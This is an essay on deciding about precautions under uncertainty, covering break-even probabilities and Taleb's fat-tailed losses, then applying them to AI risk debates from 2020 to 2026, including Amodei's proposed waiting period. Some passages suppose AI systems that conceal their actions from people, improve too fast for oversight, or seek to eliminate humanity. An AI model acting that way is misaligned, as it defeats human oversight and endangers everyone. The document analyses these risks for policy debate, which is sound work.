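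Resilience does make precise forecasts less important. If five unrelated threats each had a 2% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, spending $100 billion to avert 20% of the loss from just one of them wouldn't be worth it under the decision rule, because that threat would need a 5% chance of happening for the spending to break even. But if the same $100 billion bought spare hospital capacity or a stockpile that would avert 20% of the loss from any of the five, it would save $200 billion on average. A government can justify buying it without knowing which disaster to expect, though it still needs a rough idea of how likely disasters are in total.

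### Rare and extreme losses

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, was among those who warned early about the virus. When a reader of Windows on Theory commented that Taleb had been the most accurate, as usual, someone replied that the only paper of his they could find, dated 26 January, had so little detail that it could have been about SARS or any other infectious disease. That makes the paper weak evidence of foresight, but Taleb argues that one can know a class of events is dangerous without being able to forecast any particular one.

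Taleb objects that forecasts like the 3% give the chance of crossing a threshold but not how far past it the outcome may go. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The trader thinks that a rise is more likely but that a fall could be enormous.

How much this matters depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning its most extreme outcomes. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for fat tails, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. Doubling *x* cuts that chance to an eighth if α is 3, but only to about a third if α is 1.5, so extreme losses are much more common when α is lower.

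Suppose a loss has already passed a threshold *K*. The chance that it also passes some larger value *x* is (*K*/*x*)^α. To get the average loss, start with *K* and add up these chances for every value above it:

average loss beyond *K* = *K* + ∫ (*K*/*x*)^α d*x*, from *K* to infinity = *K* + *K*/(α − 1) = *K*α/(α − 1)

This holds when α is greater than 1. The average is 1.5*K* when α is 3 and 3*K* when α is 1.5. So two diseases could each have a 3% chance of killing more than a million people, and a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated about both. Yet the expected deaths from those outcomes could be 45,000 for one and 90,000 for the other. Multiplying 3% by a million gives 30,000, which is too low for both. If α is 1.1, the expected deaths are 330,000.

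If the exponent is 1 or below, the average death toll is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied epidemics over the past 2,500 years and concluded that their death tolls are extremely fat-tailed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put the exponent below 1. The evidence is limited to 72 outbreaks notable enough for historians to record, and estimates of ancient death tolls are rough. The true average is also finite, because a disease can't kill more people than exist. If the exponent is exactly 1 and no disease can kill more than 8 billion people, epidemics that kill more than a million people kill about 10 million on average.

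Taleb and his co-authors agree with Alexander that people shouldn't wait for proof before taking precautions. They argue that more uncertainty makes precaution more obviously right. For example, a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off while the plane is still on the ground. Exponential growth is one reason, because uncertainty about the number of doublings raises the average number of cases. If cases will double six times, one case becomes 64. If they are equally likely to double four or eight times, the average is still six doublings, but the average number of cases is 136.

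They disagree with Tetlock and call his tournaments a "masquerade" when people use them to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that they never designed the tournaments for that. The questions mostly concerned events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening soon, so that forecasters could learn from the results. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say forecasters can get better at telling real threats from harmless ones, but policymakers have to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more of the real threats.

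In their illustrative figures, to catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms for 50% of the harmless ones, and ordinary forecasters for 67%. The table applies these figures to the invented example of 100 threats, ten of them real. Each alarm costs $100 billion, and each correct alarm averts $2 trillion in losses.

| Real threats caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | Net gain | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | Net gain |
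|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | $8.1 trillion | 31% | $6.7 trillion |
| 84% | 50% | $11.5 trillion | 67% | $9.9 trillion |
| 99% | 90% | $10.7 trillion | 96% | $10.2 trillion |
| 100% (act on everything) | 100% | $10.0 trillion | 100% | $10.0 trillion |

With superforecasters, the government does best by ignoring half of the harmless threats, even though it also misses 16% of the real ones. But if each catastrophe cost $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, acting on all 100 threats would gain $190 trillion, the largest gain of any row, and forecasting skill would add almost nothing. Tetlock's programme is most useful when losses are moderate, and Taleb's advice is best when they are enormous compared with the cost of precautions.

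Even then, someone has to decide which threats belong on the list. Taleb and his co-authors admit that there are "frivolous risk claims" and limit their principle to systemic risks that multiply, as epidemics do. Tetlock and colleagues answer that this leaves open how improbable a story must be before we can ignore it. Without some judgement of probability, anyone with a frightening enough story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider could veto the technology. An infinite expected loss makes this problem worse, because any chance above zero would then justify any precaution.

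Tetlock's side acknowledges that nobody knows how well superforecasters judge very rare events. In a 2013 passage quoted in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Taleb and Tetlock wrote that no one had worked out how to test probabilities below 1% in a tournament. If a forecaster gave 100 separate disasters a 1% chance each and was right, there would be a 37% chance that none would happen. If the true chance of each were 0.1%, that figure would be 90%, so we would learn little even from 100 questions.

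In their 2023 reply, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues say that skill at predicting whether a loss will pass *K* provides no information about the expected loss beyond it. This goes too far, because in the Pareto formula halving the chance of passing *K* halves the expected loss if α stays the same. They are right that α may change, and that a change in the distribution can make disasters both rarer and worse. They also ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a practical difference. Usually it wouldn't, because few decisions have a break-even point between the two. Tetlock and his co-authors choose a more favourable case, a president who learns in the autumn of 2019 that the chance of a pandemic has risen from 1% to 10%. In the invented example, that rise is enough to make precautions worthwhile.

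Taleb's mathematics therefore changes an input to Alexander's rule but doesn't refute the rule. *L* has to be the average loss across all outcomes that count as a catastrophe, instead of the loss at the threshold, and this lowers the break-even probability. But when α is near 1, a small error in estimating it changes *L* enormously, so a government can't rely on a single break-even figure. A reporter who followed Alexander's advice and got the answer "10%" would still need to ask how bad the worst outcomes within that 10% could be.

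## The argument applied to AI risk, 2020 to 2026

### Lessons drawn in 2020

By the middle of 2020, AI safety researchers were using the pandemic to think about AI risk. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compared it with a "slow takeoff", in which AI systems become powerful over years rather than suddenly. She concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. A slow takeoff could give people time to learn from earlier systems, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem, but Krakovna pointed out that governments had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and wasted them. They didn't apply the lessons of SARS, and many failed to use February to buy protective equipment and expand testing. In March, articles were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu.

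Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), disagreed. He first argued that the pandemic had brought many new problems, but conceded the point when others replied that governments had also failed at familiar ones. He kept two other objections. The first was that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the decisions can be spread over several years. The second was that people can prevent harm from AI by not deploying a dangerous system, but cannot choose to stop new viruses from appearing. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed that these measures would make pandemics rarer, but not that they would eliminate them.

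Shah's second objection means that a precaution against AI could prevent a much larger share of the loss than one against a virus that is already spreading. But developers would have to hold a system back before it had hurt anyone, which is when Alexander expects people to wait for proof.

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, also from 2020, credits Alexander and the philosopher Toby Ord with explaining, before the pandemic, that governments would be slow because people don't understand expected value. Its author was surprised by how strongly governments and the public reacted once they did. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that people wouldn't obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. In the United States, people became careful when cases rose and relaxed when they fell, which kept the number of people each case infected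 close to one.

A late reaction has limits, though. European lockdowns cut the number of people each case infected by about four-fifths, from 3 or 4 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The same proportional cut would have reduced a starting number of 2 to 0.4, ending the outbreak quickly, but it would have reduced 8 only to 1.6, and the epidemic would have kept growing.

People could react to COVID because they saw the case counts every day and still had time to change the outcome. An AI system that concealed its actions, or improved within weeks, might give them neither that information nor that time. The post imagines a slow takeoff in which people ignore the warnings for years and then suddenly ban AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late. One commenter added that staying at home protected the person doing it as well as everyone else. A company that stops developing AI while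 others continue benefits much less.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In 2023 Alexander used his pandemic argument against the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody knew at the start what changes printing or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He expected AI to overturn a great deal, but he thought that arguing about the distant future makes people too pessimistic, because it is much easier to describe destruction than to see how a changed world would work. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other imaginable future. He thought people had been right, on balance, to go ahead with fire, and that they should go ahead with AI.

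Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), names the fallacy of going from "nobody can know what will happen" to "it will be fine". In his example, if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, people would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason not to worry.

Alexander then considers a better version of Cowen's argument, in which the base rate is low because none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed humanity. He replies with a different base rate. He says a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as when *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, and the earlier species was wiped out each time. The first comparison gives a risk of about 0% and the second about 100%. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis". Choosing between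 the comparisons requires an argument about AI, which Alexander says Cowen hasn't made.

In another version of the argument, extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so it has a 1% chance. Alexander replies that, by this reasoning, he could make the starship safer by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit. In the last version he considers, a danger nobody has proved has zero probability. He compares this to doctors in early 2020 who said there was "no evidence" that the coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

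Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and complained that "distant possibility" could mean 1%, 5% or 33%. He also said that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule has the same flaw he found in the hundred futures, because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. For example, "AI kills everyone", "AI makes life much better" and "AI changes little" can't all have a 50% chance, even if someone is totally uncertain about each.

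Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a probability small. But Cowen was also recommending an action, and the starship example leaves out the downside of caution. Nobody gives up anything valuable by worrying about a starship, while slowing AI could delay medicines and economic growth. Cowen can reasonably say that the effects of slowing AI are as hard to foresee as those of building it, and that new technologies have usually been worth having. But his examples, such as fire, involve mistakes that people survived, so they can't show how to weigh a loss that humanity would never recover from.

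### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, largely agree with Alexander that giving a unique event a probability is fine in principle. They object to governments using the existing estimates for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

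The asteroid impact that Alexander used in 2020 to mock complacency is one of the few catastrophes with a well-grounded probability estimate. Scientists can work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For human extinction from AI, there are no past cases to count and there is no comparable theory.

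The estimates also differ widely. Participants in a tournament that began in 2022 spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results.

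A good record on other questions can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. But the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and the scoring penalty on those questions is tiny. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

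If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk can seem to justify stopping AI development, and if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero can. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom should give them reasons they could accept, and that a guessed probability isn't such a reason. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

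One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor replied that uncertainty is also a problem for their own argument. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no past cases or theory to support that claim either. The reader accepted their test for policies and asked for a second one, that a policy should also be helpful if the risk is high.

People who work on these risks disagree widely about the probabilities. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. In 2020, Wei Dai thought that most prominent AI risk researchers gave figures between 1% and 10%, though they weren't all answering the same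 question. One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, so the sample probably leaves out many lower estimates.

Even so, we can use the break-even probability to find decisions that don't depend on who is right. As an invented example, if we value 8 billion lives at $1 million each, losing them all would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. We also treat disempowerment as equally bad, though some respondents would not.

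| Invented precaution | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of the strongest models | $100 billion | 1% | 0.125% |
| A long halt to AI development | $20 trillion | 10% | 2.5% |
| The same halt, widely evaded | $20 trillion | 0.5% | 50% |

Everyone in the survey and the median superforecaster should support the testing. Everyone in the survey should also support a halt that works, but the median superforecaster should oppose it. If developers widely evade the halt, even the survey's median respondent should oppose it. How well a precaution works can therefore matter as much as the whole disagreement between estimates of 5% and 95%, and a survey that asks only for the chance of disaster doesn't measure how well precautions work.

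Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers noticed a related problem. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much deflection would help. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a useful product, so it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

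Policies that are worth adopting for other reasons don't have this problem, because their break-even probability is zero. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would be useful whether or not AI threatens humanity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, much as Kay and King did for pandemics.

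### Comparing AI with February 2020

The best-known comparison with COVID-19 in 2026 draws little on Alexander's argument. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) begins, "Think back to February 2020." Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, believed that something much bigger than the pandemic was about to surprise most people. AI already did the technical part of his job, and he expected it to do the same in law, finance and medicine within a few years. He wrote that he and his colleagues were describing what had already happened to them and were "not making predictions".

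Alexander's argument is for people who think a disaster probably won't happen. Shumer, by contrast, told his readers that upheaval was coming, and he wrote mostly about jobs. He comes closest to Alexander when he says that anyone who believes "even partially" in serious disruption should build up savings and be careful about debt. Like Tufekci's advice to store two or three weeks of food, this requires little sacrifice and doesn't depend on an accurate forecast.

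Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, objected that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people. They thought fear was already pushing legislators to clamp down on AI, and that the panicked behaviour of 2020 hadn't been well calibrated even for a pandemic. This is a fair warning about the downsides of precaution, which Alexander's 2020 post left out and which anyone applying its argument to AI has to weigh.

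Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, a newsletter column from the same month, objected that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. That is true but not very reassuring, because the early part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential, and cases were still in that part in February 2020. His stronger objection is that anyone could catch the virus, so it made sense to warn everyone at once, whereas AI will reach different jobs at different times, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust. For example, a surgeon didn't need to change course the month the column came out just because AI had become good at writing software.

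In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* (2026), Jacob Zucker applies Alexander's post directly to AI and calls the post the canonical piece on probabilistic thinking during the pandemic. He gives Alexander's asteroid, which was certain to hit in a few weeks, a 10% chance of hitting instead, and says we would still prepare. He concludes that even a modest probability of AI changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution and the Enlightenment combined should dominate planning, because the change would be so large.

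Zucker takes the probabilities from a Metaculus question about which of five worlds we will live in by 2050. Its 269 forecasters gave 10% to AI progress fizzling out, 30% to powerful AI that remains a tool and mostly does good, and 30% to similarly powerful AI that leads to surveillance and concentrated power. In the other two worlds, AI improves itself and becomes something like an alien species, which is benevolent (18%) or causes human extinction (12%).

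Zucker recognises that different worlds call for different policies. But he suggests in a footnote that even a very low probability of the dystopia or of extinction would be a reason to try to make AI fizzle by law, if that were possible. His own figures don't support this, because forcing AI to fizzle would avoid two bad worlds with a combined probability of 42% and give up two good ones with a combined probability of 48%. A small chance of an enormous effect isn't enough to justify a policy when the effect might be good. Forcing AI to fizzle might still be right, since extinction is permanent, but deciding that would require comparing how good and how bad these worlds are.

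Zucker also describes Kelsey Piper's Twitter thread of March 2020. Piper wrote that she had told her family in early February to plan for quarantine, but had softened her articles because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials. This weakens Alexander's best example, because she seems to have privately thought a disaster more likely than her article suggested.

### Alexander's estimates in June 2026

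Alexander has since replaced his single 33% estimate with several conditional ones. *My AI Opinions* (2026) defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage, he thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs to cross this point would want to eliminate humanity. Given companies' current safety efforts, he puts the chance at 20%.

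If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned or serve an abhorrent regime, or a bioweapon or nuclear war might come first. The 30% applies only if the first disaster doesn't happen, so one can't simply add it to the 20%. His 2023 figure of 33% was for extinction and had no stated condition about safety work, so the drop to 20% doesn't show that he has become more optimistic.

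Alexander also thinks there is about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. That seems to imply that his "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe, should fall from 20% to perhaps 12%. He leaves it at 20%. He says pauses are more likely in futures that were already going well, and that a pause mostly postpones the danger, which doesn't lower the eventual probability. He then admits that he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low. His admission illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's objection well, because it shows that even an honest forecaster can explain his number in detail and still choose it partly for how it sounds.

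Alexander treats pausing AI more carefully than he treated distancing in 2020, because this time he estimates the risks of the precaution itself. He makes up figures for a 30-year pause: a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with bioweapons during the pause, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. He notes that the total is almost as high as his p(doom). To offset 15 percentage points of new risk, a 30-year pause would have to remove three quarters of a 20% risk from AI. If the other dangers are spread evenly over time, a five-year pause adds only about 2.5 points and would have to remove an eighth of the AI risk. Alexander supports a pause, "nervously but committedly", and considers the shorter ones easy decisions.

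He gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" (an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as COVID-19 did in March 2020) before the point of no return. In 2020, that fright set off a late but surprisingly strong response. By his estimate, there is only about an even chance that a similar fright will come in time to set off such a response to AI.

### The 60 to 90 day wait

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a much smaller precaution than a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent successive AI models from each building the next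 without humans understanding or intervening.

Amodei gives no probability of disaster. He says that careful choices can make the risk very small, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, because AI has benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first.

The target may appeal even to people who doubt the large probabilities. Narayanan doesn't think AI is close to an intelligence explosion, but he has called a fully closed loop of AI improving AI "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power. His remark supports regulating the loop that Amodei's waiting period is meant to control, but it doesn't endorse the waiting period itself.

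David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't. This objection is stronger against the testing and paperwork than against the wait, which would apply only to companies building frontier models.

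Other critics think the wait would achieve too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would delay it by 37 days. Amodei had earlier argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and by this estimate his proposal would gain much less time than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a 60 to 90 day wait to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates aren't independent, since both rely on modelling by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project.

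A four-month delay could still be worthwhile. Suppose it costs $2 trillion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would again cost $8,000 trillion. At the survey's median probability of 25%, the delay breaks even if it averts 0.1% of the expected loss. The required share rises to 0.5% at the survey's lowest answer, 5%, and to about 6.6% at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A delay may not avert anything by itself, as Alexander says of pauses. It helps only if it gives someone time to find a fault in the new model and someone can then act on it. Amodei's plan would let the government block dangerous training and releases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risk small. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He thinks that making the risk very small would take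 many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China because the United States isn't that far ahead.
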